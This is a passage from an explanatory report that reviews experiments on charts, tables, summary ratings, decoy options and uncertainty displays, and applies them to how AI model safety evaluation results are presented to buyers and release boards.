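His follow-up, *The Effect of Emergent Features on Judgments of Quantity* (2008), again found that a chart's shape distorted how people read single values, and linked each distortion to a known visual illusion.

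### Judging several measures at once

The usual argument for radar charts is that joining the values into a single object lets a reader take in the overall result without adding up the parts. Earlier studies had supported this. *The Effect of Emergent Features on Judgments of Quantity* tested it in a second experiment, in which people combined several values into one overall comparison. Of the three chart types, people performed worst with the radar chart. Their answers suggested that they took in some polygons as whole shapes and went through others one value at a time. Readers might have to go through Model A's uneven polygon one value at a time too, though that is a guess.

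Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, measured how accurately and quickly people identified a state from four displays. People did best with a display the researchers had designed for the purpose, followed by a bar graph, a display of letters and numbers, and lastly a polar graphic, which is related to the radar chart. They did worse with the polar graphic than with letters and numbers, even though its polygon shape is supposed to help with this kind of task.

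Yael Albo and colleagues were building a national composite index of information technology use and needed a way to display its components. The University of Haifa's *Composite Indicator Visualization* describes how they compared a radar chart with a circle chart and a flower chart, which gives each measure its own petal and is used in the OECD's Better Life Index. Participants used real data to perform a range of tasks that readers of such an index might have. They performed worst with the radar chart and liked it least. Which of the other two worked better depended on the task.

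A second experiment compared still and moving displays of change over time. People again did better with the flower chart than with the radar chart, whether the display moved or not. Since all the designs are circular, the circle alone can't explain the radar chart's poor results. The lines joining its values may be the cause, but the designs differ in other ways too. The experiments don't show how a flower chart compares with bars.

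Circular layouts may make positions harder to remember. Diehl, Beck and Burch, in *Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations*, showed 674 internet users a rectangular or circular grid with one or three coloured cells. The grid appeared for one second, disappeared for one second, then returned with one cell no longer coloured, and participants clicked where that cell had been. They were right 60 percent of the time with rectangular grids and 55 percent with circular ones, and their correct answers were about a quarter of a second faster with rectangular grids. The circular grid was slightly better when there was only one cell to remember, and also in the second half of the session, so part of its disadvantage may disappear with practice. The experiment used grids rather than the polygons of radar charts, but someone comparing two radar charts side by side also has to remember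 a position while looking from one to the other.

### Recognising profiles and outliers

The best evidence in favour of radar charts comes from a different task, finding items with similar profiles. In *Kiviat Defense*, Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues (2023) showed 40 volunteers the records of 16 or 36 cancer patients on seven measures and asked for the three patients most similar to a given one. One display showed each patient as a small filled radar chart. Another showed each patient as spokes of different lengths, with no outline. The third was a parallel coordinates plot, in which each patient is a line running across axes placed side by side.

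An error of 0 in the next table means someone found the three closest patients. An error of 5 means the chosen patients were on average five ranks too far down the list. Choosing at random would give an error of 6 with 16 patients and an error of 16 with 36 patients.

| Display | Error with 16 patients | Error with 36 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Filled radar charts, side by side | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Spokes without an outline, side by side | 2.6 | 6.2 |
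| Parallel coordinates, all in one plot | 4.0 | 10.8 |

Participants did clearly better with the filled charts than with the parallel coordinates, and they most often named the filled charts as the easiest display. The advantage of filled charts over plain spokes was not statistically significant. Mantovani and colleagues didn't test bar charts, so their results support small side-by-side charts of this kind over one crowded plot, but not radar charts over bars.

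Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues (2014) had found the opposite about outlines in *The Influence of Contour on Similarity Perception of Star Glyphs*. A star glyph is a miniature radar chart, usually without labels. Twelve visualisation experts and twelve novices tried to pick, from eight stars, the one whose values were closest to those of a central star. When the stars showed ten measures, the experts chose correctly 67 percent of the time with spokes only, 42 percent with spokes and an outline, and 25 percent with an outline only. The novices did poorly with all three versions.

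At least half of the wrong choices with outlines were rotated or scaled copies of the central star. A rotated copy has the same shape but assigns each value to a different measure. In a safety evaluation, one model could be weak on weapons and its rotated copy weak on defamation. A scaled copy has the same proportions at a lower level, like a model that responds safely half as often in every category. People who match shapes will tend to treat such models as alike.

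The design of the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Fuchs and colleagues included rotated and scaled copies among the candidates, while Mantovani and colleagues drew real patients at random and so would rarely have included such copies. Mantovani and colleagues also scored answers by cosine similarity, which treats a scaled copy as a perfect match, but the displays ranked in the same order under a measure that counts differences in level. Filled radar charts therefore seem useful for finding broadly similar profiles, but a buyer should check the numbers before treating two models as equally safe.

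Klippel, Hardisty and colleagues, in *Colour-enhanced star plot glyphs*, report that conspicuous shapes, such as a star with one spike, affect how people classify the data. Assigning the measures to different axes changes these shapes. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, compared placing measures with similar values next to each other, which gives smooth shapes, with placing dissimilar measures next to each other, which gives spikes. Fifteen students sorted sets of 50 star glyphs, each with eight axes, into groups and set aside any that belonged to none.

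The students grouped the stars slightly better with the spiky shapes, scoring 0.69 against 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap widened when two of the eight axes held random values, with scores of 0.58 and 0.52. Most of the students still preferred the look of the smooth shapes. Porter and Niksiar's rule of maximising total area tends to put related measures next to each other, so it may produce charts that people like better but group slightly less accurately.

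How well students found outliers depended much more on what the axes showed than on their order. The typical overlap between the stars that students set aside and the true outliers was 0.8 when every axis was informative, but only 0.33 with two random axes. Hazard categories with unreliable tests could act like these random axes and hide an unusual model on a safety chart.

### Overlaying several AI models

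Radar charts did well in these experiments when each item had its own chart, but overlaying the polygons of several AI models on one chart loses that advantage. Mantovani and colleagues tried overlaid star plots in a pilot with five people and left them out of the main experiment. With the larger number of items, errors were 22 percent higher than with parallel coordinates, and the task took 49 percent longer. Parallel coordinates then did worst in the main experiment. The pilot was very small, and a chart of three or four AI models is far less cluttered than one of 36 patients. Still, designers report trouble even with a few polygons. According to Nightingale's *The Stellar Chart*, overlaying two or more semitransparent polygons sometimes brings out a clear difference, but usually crowds the chart and leaves no room for printed values. It suggests separate charts with the same order of categories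 and the same scale. Separate charts have a drawback too, because Cleveland and McGill's participants judged areas less accurately when the shapes were further apart.

One strength of overlaying models on a radar chart is that all their results for a hazard category, such as weapons, are on the same axis, so the reader can compare positions along a common scale. A bar chart that groups the models by hazard category allows the same comparison without crossing polygons. Printing the values would still be sensible, given what Peebles found about neighbouring bars.

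The type of question matters more than the number of models. A procurement officer needs to read single values to find which model is safest on cyberattacks, and to combine values to find which is safest overall. Radar charts did badly at both tasks. They are better suited to a regulator looking for models with similar weaknesses among 30, or to a developer checking whether an update has changed a model's profile, although a rotated or scaled shape can still mislead them.

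Reference lines should help with overlays, although nobody in these studies tested them on overlaid polygons. In a third experiment, Fuchs and colleagues found that tick marks and gridlines helped people judge the similarity of stars with outlines, but not of stars drawn only as spokes. A line at a minimum requirement may be especially useful. In the examples Peebles describes, people misjudged how far a value was from the average, but the mean of their readings stayed on the correct side of the average line. Those values were far from the line, however, and a model that misses a requirement by one point could still appear to pass.

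The experiments used three to ten measures, where the number is known, while AILuminate has twelve hazard categories. In the tests by Fuchs and colleagues, accuracy fell from 77 percent with three measures to 41 percent with ten, so a radar chart of twelve categories is likely to be harder to read than most of the charts in these studies. Significance's *Off the radar* warns that an even number of categories, such as twelve, can lead readers to contrast categories simply because they are on opposite sides of a radial chart.

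The participants also had nothing at stake, and several experiments encouraged or forced them to answer quickly. They were more like someone glancing at a chart in a launch announcement than a release board with an hour to study the results. A board can also look up the exact values if the developer has published them.

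## Experiments on choosing from tables and summary ratings

Someone who has read every value correctly still has to choose a model. In *Supporting Informed Consumer Health Care Decisions*, Hibbard and Peters (2003) explain that people making such a choice have to interpret the figures, identify the important ones, weight them by their own needs and make trade-offs between them. Their review covers how people choose hospitals and health insurance, where a report may compare more than 15 plans on 10 to 12 measures. A safety report on 20 models and twelve hazard categories would be about as demanding. When a comparison becomes too demanding, people often decide on the basis of one factor and play down the rest.

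Hibbard and Peters also argue that people facing an unfamiliar and complex choice rarely have fixed priorities and work out what matters to them on the spot, partly from how the information is displayed. If buyers of AI models do the same, a display could change which hazards they care about. Most experiments on this subject concern health care, holidays or lottery tickets. Two used AI models, but neither showed people safety evaluation results.

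### Tables, charts and the task

The theory of cognitive fit, proposed by the information systems researcher Iris Vessey in 1991, holds that people solve a problem better when the display matches the task. Tables suit looking up exact values, and graphs suit seeing relations between values. A buyer who wants to know whether Model A reaches 50 percent on a weapons evaluation should use a table, while a regulator looking for a trend across 30 models should use a graph. *Task-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations* (Saket, 2017) likewise recommends different displays for different tasks, based on experimental data.

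Choosing a model involves both kinds of task, so the theory doesn't settle which display is best for it. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, had participants choose a holiday package using a table, a parallel coordinates plot, or a scatterplot matrix (a grid of small plots for pairs of attributes). Nobody can say which holiday is objectively best, so the researchers scored each choice by how consistent it was with the importance the participant gave to each attribute. The three displays performed about equally on most measures, but participants decided faster with the table.

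*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* describes a similar comparison, in which people chose about as accurately from radar charts as from heat maps, parallel coordinates and scatterplot matrices. This is surprising, because radar charts did badly when people had to read single values or combine several. Perhaps a rough impression is often enough for a good choice, or the measures of accuracy were too coarse to detect a difference. Dimara and colleagues ask for more sensitive measures. Accuracy improved when participants saw fewer options and considered fewer criteria, so cutting a list of 20 models to four may help a buyer more than redrawing the chart.

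Tables may have a further advantage for a buyer who already favours a vendor. Xiong (2022) gave online workers reasoning problems in which they might overweight evidence for their existing beliefs. The workers reasoned more accurately from tables than from bar charts of the same data.

### Making a figure easy to judge

The psychologist Christopher Hsee used the term evaluability for how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad. A measure that is hard to judge alone gets little weight when people see one option at a time, and more when they see the options together. A buyer who reads only Model A's report may not know whether a 30 percent rate of safe responses on weapons is normal, but can judge the price at once. If the buyer also sees Model B's 60 percent, Model A's rate is clearly poor and will probably count for more. The buyer still can't tell from the comparison whether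 60 percent is good enough. Toma and Bell have tested side-by-side comparison on government officials.

Publishers can also make a figure easier to judge by adding symbols or sorting the options. In laboratory experiments that Hibbard and Peters describe, some consumers saw each health plan's performance marked with three stars for above average, two for average and one for below average, while others saw the same information without stars. In a second comparison, the plans appeared either unsorted or with the best performers first within each price band. Both changes led more people to choose better-performing plans. In the experiment with stars, the best plan was also the most expensive, so participants who chose it accepted a higher price for quality.

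Labels had a similar effect in four studies led by Ellen Peters, which Medical Xpress (2009) summarises. When labels explained the quality figures, 54 percent of participants chose a higher-quality health plan, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the figures alone. Among older adults, 54 percent did so with labels and 35 percent without. People who saw the labels also relied less on their mood.

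*Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards*, a review of 13 articles, includes evidence that tables with words or stars work better than tables of numbers. Physicians preferred numbers with traffic-light colours. According to *Why Does the Presentation of Health Care Quality Scores Matter?*, guidance from the US health agency AHRQ, displays that are easy to judge could lead four times as many people to interpret the results correctly. In some comparisons, however, people picked the hospital with the best clinical results more often from numbers than from stars.

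Colour can also change how people judge a borderline result. Busciglio, Goetz and Neider (2025), in *Improving health data visualizations*, showed made-up cholesterol results to 138 people. Colour helped them recognise normal values as acceptable in tables, but made them more likely to judge borderline values unacceptable on a number line. A publisher who colours a safety table has to decide where yellow ends and red begins, and readers may treat that boundary as an expert judgment.

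Leaving information out can help too. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which 303 working-age adults chose between hospitals. In the first, people who saw fewer measures understood the important ones better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, making only the more important measure easier to judge also led to more choices of higher-quality hospitals. In the third, people understood the results better and made better choices when higher numbers meant better care than when lower numbers did. The benefits were largest for people with weak number skills.

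The third experiment supports reporting the rate of safe responses instead of the rate of violations. A publisher can still keep the harms prominent by naming them in the heading. In an experiment by Hibbard and colleagues, people understood health plan results better and gave them more weight when the message was about protecting themselves from problems than when it was about getting the best quality.

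How far to shorten a safety report remains unclear. The experiment in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* assigned 414 people to see 3, 7, 11 or 15 measures of three hospitals. It found no ideal number of measures, and the readers' characteristics and skills seemed to matter more. About 40 percent had difficulty with the two questions testing number skills. Procurement officers may be better with numbers than these participants, but a public safety label has to work for both groups.

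### Inferior options that change the choice

Suppose the buyer also considers a third model, Model C, which gives safe responses in 85 percent of tests on privacy, defamation and hate speech, and in 30 percent of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Model A is at least as good in every category, so a buyer who cares only about these results has no reason to choose Model C. Yet including Model C may make Model A more attractive. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and call the inferior option a decoy.

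In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) asked 305 online participants to choose a gym from a table or a scatterplot. One gym scored 5 for cleanliness and 2 for variety of machines, and the other scored 2 for cleanliness and 5 for variety. Some participants also saw a decoy, a third gym that matched one of the first two on that gym's stronger attribute but scored 1 on its weaker one.

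| Display | Strength shared by the decoy and one gym | Change in the share choosing that gym |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Variety | +20 points |
| Table | Cleanliness | −6 points |
| Scatterplot | Variety | +3 points |
| Scatterplot | Cleanliness | +18 points |

With about 50 people in each group, the two small changes could easily be due to chance. The combined results still supported an attraction effect in both formats. Only one person chose a decoy, so participants evidently recognised the decoys as inferior.

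The second experiment used crowded scatterplots of lottery tickets, with small real winnings. Each plot had two sensible tickets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, and 10 to 20 decoys clustered near one of the two. The 73 participants saw each pair of sensible tickets twice, with the decoys near a different ticket each time. On average, they chose the ticket with the better chance 15 percentage points more often when the decoys were near it (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 22). Few seemed to have a reason for this, since only four of the 65 who were asked about the uneven distribution of tickets gave an explanation they'd had in mind while choosing.

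The researchers excluded people who always picked the ticket with the best chance of winning, who made up 27 percent of submissions. The 15-point effect therefore applies to people without such a firm rule. By analogy, a decoy should be less likely to sway a buyer who has already ruled out any model scoring below 50 percent on weapons.

The effect has two main explanations. One is that a decoy gives people an easy way to justify a hard choice, since they can say that Model A beats Model C. The other is that the decoy may make the strength it shares with Model A seem more important. For example, a list full of models with good privacy scores can make privacy look like the main issue. Both explanations require people to notice that one option beats the decoy. This is easy with two measures but harder in a table with six hazard categories, so the effect may be weaker there.

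A vendor could list older or smaller versions of its own model as decoys in a comparison without giving any false figures. A later study of scatterplots, *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019), found that highlighting the best options weakened the bias, and that letting people remove inferior options from view strongly reduced it. But a publisher who hides Model C has to know everything the buyer cares about, because Model C may be a reasonable choice if it costs half as much as Model A.

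### Understanding a model and trusting it

Whether a clearer display increases trust depends on what it reveals. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, who saw explanations of a biased model that recommended whether to approve loans. In a test set, the model recommended loans for 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women.

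In the first part, 438 participants each saw seven loan cases explained with one of six existing displays. They answered questions about how the model reached its recommendations, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: bars and a table of each factor's influence | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall: a stack of arrows, one per factor | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
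| SHAP force: one bar divided among the factors | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5: a coloured table of influences | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles: a graph for each factor | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors: if-then rules with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.28). This seemed to be because they noticed the bias, since understanding had no significant link with trust once the analysis accounted for perceived bias.

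Three further experiments tested cause and effect. In the first, the researchers added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles, which otherwise leave readers to infer each factor's influence from a graph. This improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, raised perceived bias by 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26. In the second, participants saw either the biased model or a fairer one through the same clear display. Trust was 0.44 standard deviations higher for the fairer model, so a clear display can also increase trust when the model is fairer.

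The third experiment kept the biased model and changed only the design of the display. One version had extra graphs that appeared when the reader pointed at a factor, while the other was simpler and had no axes. Participants who saw the more elaborate version rated the model 0.27 standard deviations less biased and trusted it 0.20 standard deviations more, although their understanding hardly differed. These effects are small, but seeing an applicant's sex among the factors may have alerted participants to possible discrimination, so a fault that people don't expect may be easier to hide.

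Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested more directly whether extra material can win trust for a bad model. "Trust junk" is material in a display that increases trust without helping people assess the model. The researchers built a model to predict who would pass the US bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time, so the model's 93.7 percent accuracy was less impressive than it sounds.

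The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct but didn't help in judging whether the model was fair.

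The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two groups. The third group's average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. Both groups with extra material rated the model as fairer across races, but differences on the other three fairness questions were not statistically significant. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

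The groups were small and the model was deliberately extreme, but a safety page could easily have the same fault. It might accurately list the number of test prompts and the names of outside testers, and chart the prompts by language, yet leave a buyer no better informed about Model A's results on weapons. Correll and colleagues found more trust with irrelevant detail, while Kaufman and colleagues found less trust with relevant detail about a biased model. A publisher therefore can't judge a safety display by asking readers how much they trust the model after seeing it.

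### Summary ratings and the buyer's priorities

A summary rating removes irrelevant detail and saves effort. In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*, a researcher described an experiment in which people chose health plans by cost and quality. They were 14 percent more likely to choose a high-value plan when they saw a summary of its costs instead of five separate cost figures. The researcher attributed this to people inferring from the five figures that cost is especially important. A safety table with five rows for weapons and one for privacy could make weapons seem especially important in the same way.

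But a summary rating helps only if its weights match the priorities of the person choosing. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* reports a survey of 1,025 people covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. They chose between imaginary hospitals that differed in cost, travel distance and ratings. On average, an extra star was worth $1,698 to them for clinical outcomes, $691 for patient experience, $615 for safety and $218 for efficiency.

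Suppose one hospital has one more star than its rival for clinical outcomes but one fewer for both patient experience and safety. Its average across the four ratings would be lower, but based on the survey's estimates, the typical respondent would value it $392 more. Showing only the average would make the choice easier but lead that person to choose the hospital they value less.

The same can happen with Models A and B, which tie under equal weights. A law firm that wants a model to draft letters from confidential files might give 80 percent of the weight to privacy, defamation and hate speech. Model A would then score 78 and Model B 60. A counselling service for teenagers might give half of the weight to self-harm and a tenth to each other category. Model A would then score 48 and Model B would still score 60. A published rating that counted weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm double would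 favour Model B, so it would mislead the law firm, though it would suit the counselling service.

Even with the right weights, an average can misrepresent what a buyer wants. The Medicare respondents generally valued improving a hospital from poor to average more than from average to excellent. A buyer with similar preferences would choose Model B over Model A even with equal weights, because Model A's 90s would not make up for its 30s. The law firm's score of 78 also hides Model A's weakness on cyberattacks, which could matter if the model has access to the firm's computers.

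Software could calculate a separate rating for each buyer. Hibbard and Peters describe tools that ask people what matters to them and use the answers to weight the options. Such tools seem uncommon. Oral (2023) surveyed 88 visualisation tools for decision-making and found a notable lack of tools that ask for and use people's preferences. Ready-made ratings still appeal to people who don't want to set weights, but they can be hard to interpret. In a hospital choice experiment reported by the London School of Economics, older and less educated people liked overall quality ratings but found them confusing.

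A buyer comparing Models A and B could write down a weight for each category and any minimum requirements before looking at the results. People often form their priorities while reading, so someone who sees Model A's three 90s first may decide that privacy, defamation and hate speech matter most. The buyer could then compare the models side by side in a table, with the most important categories at the top, and calculate an overall score only for models that meet the minimum requirements.

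## Experiments on showing rare harms and statistical uncertainty

Suppose a buyer sets a limit of 3 percent for weapons violations, and a model breaks the safety standard in 10 of 500 weapons tests. The measured rate is 2 percent, which is below the limit, but another 500 prompts of the same kind would probably produce a slightly different count. The 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for this variation, runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent, so the true rate could be above the limit. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

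### How much a test can establish

The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of tests.

| Violations | Tests | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 10 | 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

These figures come from the Wilson method, which works well with small counts. The intervals extend further above 2 percent than below it, so the model could be worse than measured by a larger margin than it could be better.

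A model with no violations in 300 tests could still have a true violation rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of 300 safe responses is about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, when no test finds a violation, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of tests. Evaluators would therefore need about 3,000 tests without a violation to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the limit for AILuminate's top grade. If they divided 500 tests evenly among twelve hazard categories, each category would have about 42 tests, and finding no violations in one category would be compatible with a true rate of 7 percent there.

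Many evaluators use a simpler interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n tests. For 10 violations in 500 tests, this gives 0.8 to 3.2 percent, which makes the model look slightly safer than the Wilson interval does. For no violations in 300 tests, the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) accepts such methods for benchmarks with thousands of items, but finds that they usually greatly understate the uncertainty on small, specialised ones.

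Some published safety results have the oddities one would expect from this formula. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's rate of harmless responses to child safety requests as 99.90 percent, plus or minus 0.15, a range that runs past 100 percent. The same table gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 100 percent with no range. The caption doesn't define the plus-or-minus figures.

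All of this arithmetic treats the tests as independent, and safety tests often aren't. Evaluators may translate a prompt into several languages, reword it or run it more than once. A model that handles one version badly will probably handle the others badly too, so the extra versions add less information than new prompts would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced a remedy from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. The clustered standard error adds a term for responses that belong to the same group:

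Clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses i and j within a group. If responses in a group tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose the 500 weapons tests are 100 prompts in five wordings each, and the model always gets the same score on all five. The results are then equivalent to two violations in 100 tests, and the interval runs from about 0.6 to 7 percent.

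Real benchmarks fall between full independence and this extreme. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, as if the test had only about a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test with the same problems in several languages, which is closer to a multilingual safety test.

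Running each prompt several times and averaging the answers narrows the interval, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of questions. In an example where the questions range evenly from easy to hard, Miller calculates that answering each one twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and that even unlimited repeats would cut it by only two thirds.

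Ignoring uncertainty can also make the wrong model look better. Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two of three tests, so a table with the winners in bold would favour it. But neither lead is statistically significant, and one comes from a test with only 164 questions. Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third test, which has 5,000 questions, is significant. When both models have taken the same test, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes some of the random variation due to the choice of questions.

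### How often developers report intervals

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that presented language model benchmarks, and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers' own reports have been inconsistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 that all included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals for the test, while OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. But only the Gemini report left out human experts' scores, which readers need to judge whether a result is worrying.

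More recent system cards include more intervals. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra prints 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets for one set of tests, which uses a fixed list of prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. Elsewhere the card uses words instead. For example, it describes a decline on image prompts about hate as not statistically significant, which doesn't tell a reader whether the test was large enough to detect a decline that matters.

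Even a chart with error bars may not show what readers assume. The computer scientist Ian Arawjo, in statsforevals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI laboratories mostly draw bars of one standard error in each direction, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68 percent chance of covering the true value. For the model with 10 violations in 500 tests, it would run from 1.4 to 2.6 percent, and the buyer with a 3 percent limit would conclude that the model passes comfortably. A 95 percent interval would be roughly twice as wide and would extend past the limit.

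*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department (ISED), tells evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error.

### How people read error bars

A bar chart of averages can bias readers even without an interval. Reimann's *Perception of means in bar charts* explains that people tend to think a value just below the top of the bar is more likely to be part of the data than one just above it, although the average has values on both sides. Newman and Scholl described this in 2012 as the within-the-bar bias. Reimann's study found the bias again, but did not find a related error in which people mistake the top of the bar for the highest value in the data.

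Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2018), in *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*, ran three experiments on the effects of the bias. It affected participants' decisions about treatments for controlling blood sugar and was largest among people who were good at reading graphs. Replacing the bars with dots made people's readings more accurate.

Participants in these experiments did not judge violation rates, but if the bias carries over, its effect on how safe a model looks will depend on the measure. On a chart of violation rates, readers would think the true rate more likely to be below the top of the bar than above it, and so see the model as safer than the data justify. A chart of safe responses would have the opposite effect. The first error is more worrying because the true interval around a rare violation rate extends further above the rate than below it.

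Error bars also encourage people to treat every value inside them as possible and every value outside as ruled out. Arawjo recounts that Correll and Gleicher's *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (2014) found that people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour is solid across the 95 percent interval and fades beyond it. Violin plots, which are widest at the most likely values, did equally well. When two 95 percent intervals of similar size only just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, yet people often take overlapping intervals to mean that two models are equally good.

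Readers can also draw too strong a conclusion from a correct interval. A confidence interval shows how precisely a test has measured an average, whereas a prediction interval shows the range in which an individual outcome is likely to fall. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman showed people a treatment's results with either confidence intervals or prediction intervals. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment. In a second experiment, stretching the axis to cover the range of individual outcomes reduced the error, but prediction intervals and an animation showing one possible outcome after another each reduced it more.

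Trained professionals also overestimate effects when a chart shows only the precision of the average. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found this in three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. Participants got a more accurate impression when the chart also showed the spread of individual outcomes.

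This could mislead a release board. Suppose judges score each of a model's responses for safety, and Model D averages 60 and Model E averages 63, both with a standard deviation of 15 over 1,000 responses. The confidence intervals extend less than one point either side of each average, so they don't overlap and Model E looks clearly safer. But about 95 percent of Model D's responses score between 31 and 89, and about 95 percent of Model E's score between 34 and 92. In a random pair of responses, one from each model, Model E's would be safer only about 56 percent of the time. Testing ten times as many responses would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't make either model more consistent.

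The fantasy football experiment in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared eight displays of uncertainty: intervals, animations, smooth curves and dot charts, each with and without a mark for the average. The charts that gave the best estimates did not give the best decisions. Marking the average slightly biased both estimates and decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman suspected that people were judging the distance between two averages and overlooking the uncertainty. Readers could easily do the same with a safety chart that shows each model as a bold dot with a faint line through it.

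### Percentages, frequencies and icon arrays

Readers may also struggle to interpret percentages when violations are rare. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimates that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. This means about 5 violations per 10,000 outputs, or 466 per million.

Frequencies like these are easy to compare only when they have the same denominator. "1 in 50" and "1 in 100" can confuse people because the more dangerous model has the smaller number. Writing the rates as "20 in 1,000" and "10 in 1,000" gives that model the larger number. Different denominators can mislead people badly. In Yamagishi's (1997) *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice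 as high. They focused too much on the number of deaths and too little on the number of people, which psychologists call denominator neglect. A safety summary that reported one model's violations per 10,000 responses and another's per 100 could lead readers to make the same mistake.

An icon array makes the denominator visible. A violation rate of 2 percent might appear as a grid of 100 small figures with two coloured. The format is harder to use for very low rates, since a grid for the harassment estimate would need 10,000 figures to show five violations.

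Icon arrays seem to change decisions in some tasks but not others. *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* describes two experiments in which people decided whether to evacuate from a wildfire. They were more likely to leave when they saw the risk as an icon array than when they read it as a frequency, and different visual cues also led to different decisions. Leaving more often isn't necessarily better, because evacuation has downsides and the risk was the same in both formats. By analogy, a release board that saw violations as coloured figures might be more cautious than one that read the same rate in a sentence.

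In *A Balancing Act*, Echeverry found no such effect on decisions. The 225 participants, who reported training or experience in social work or a related field, acted as screeners on a child protection hotline. They read about one family and saw an AI tool's risk score of 57.5 out of 100, shown on a gauge or as an icon array, with either a text label or a percentage. They then classified the case as low, medium or high risk.

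| Display | Average classification (1 = low, 3 = high) | Rating of the tool's usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge with text label | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Icon array with text label | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Gauge with percentage | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Icon array with percentage | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The differences in classification were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.5). Participants rated the tool as more useful when it gave a percentage, perhaps because a number looks more precise. But this was the only statistically significant result among several questions about the tool, so it could also be due to chance.

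The study is an unpublished working draft, and Echeverry warns that the sample was small and that people may have misreported their background to earn the $5 reward. The study also tested only one risk, which was close to the middle of the scale. One participant who chose "high" explained that the score was "more than half", a shortcut that works equally well with a gauge or a grid. There is no such shortcut for a rate of 1 or 2 percent, so the null result may not apply to rare harms.

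### Relative and absolute differences

If an update cuts a model's violation rate from 2 to 1 percent, its developer can truthfully announce "half the violations" or "1 fewer violation per 100 responses". The first makes the improvement sound much larger. The change looks smaller still when reported as a rise in safe responses from 98 to 99 percent.

The relative figure says nothing about how common the problem was.

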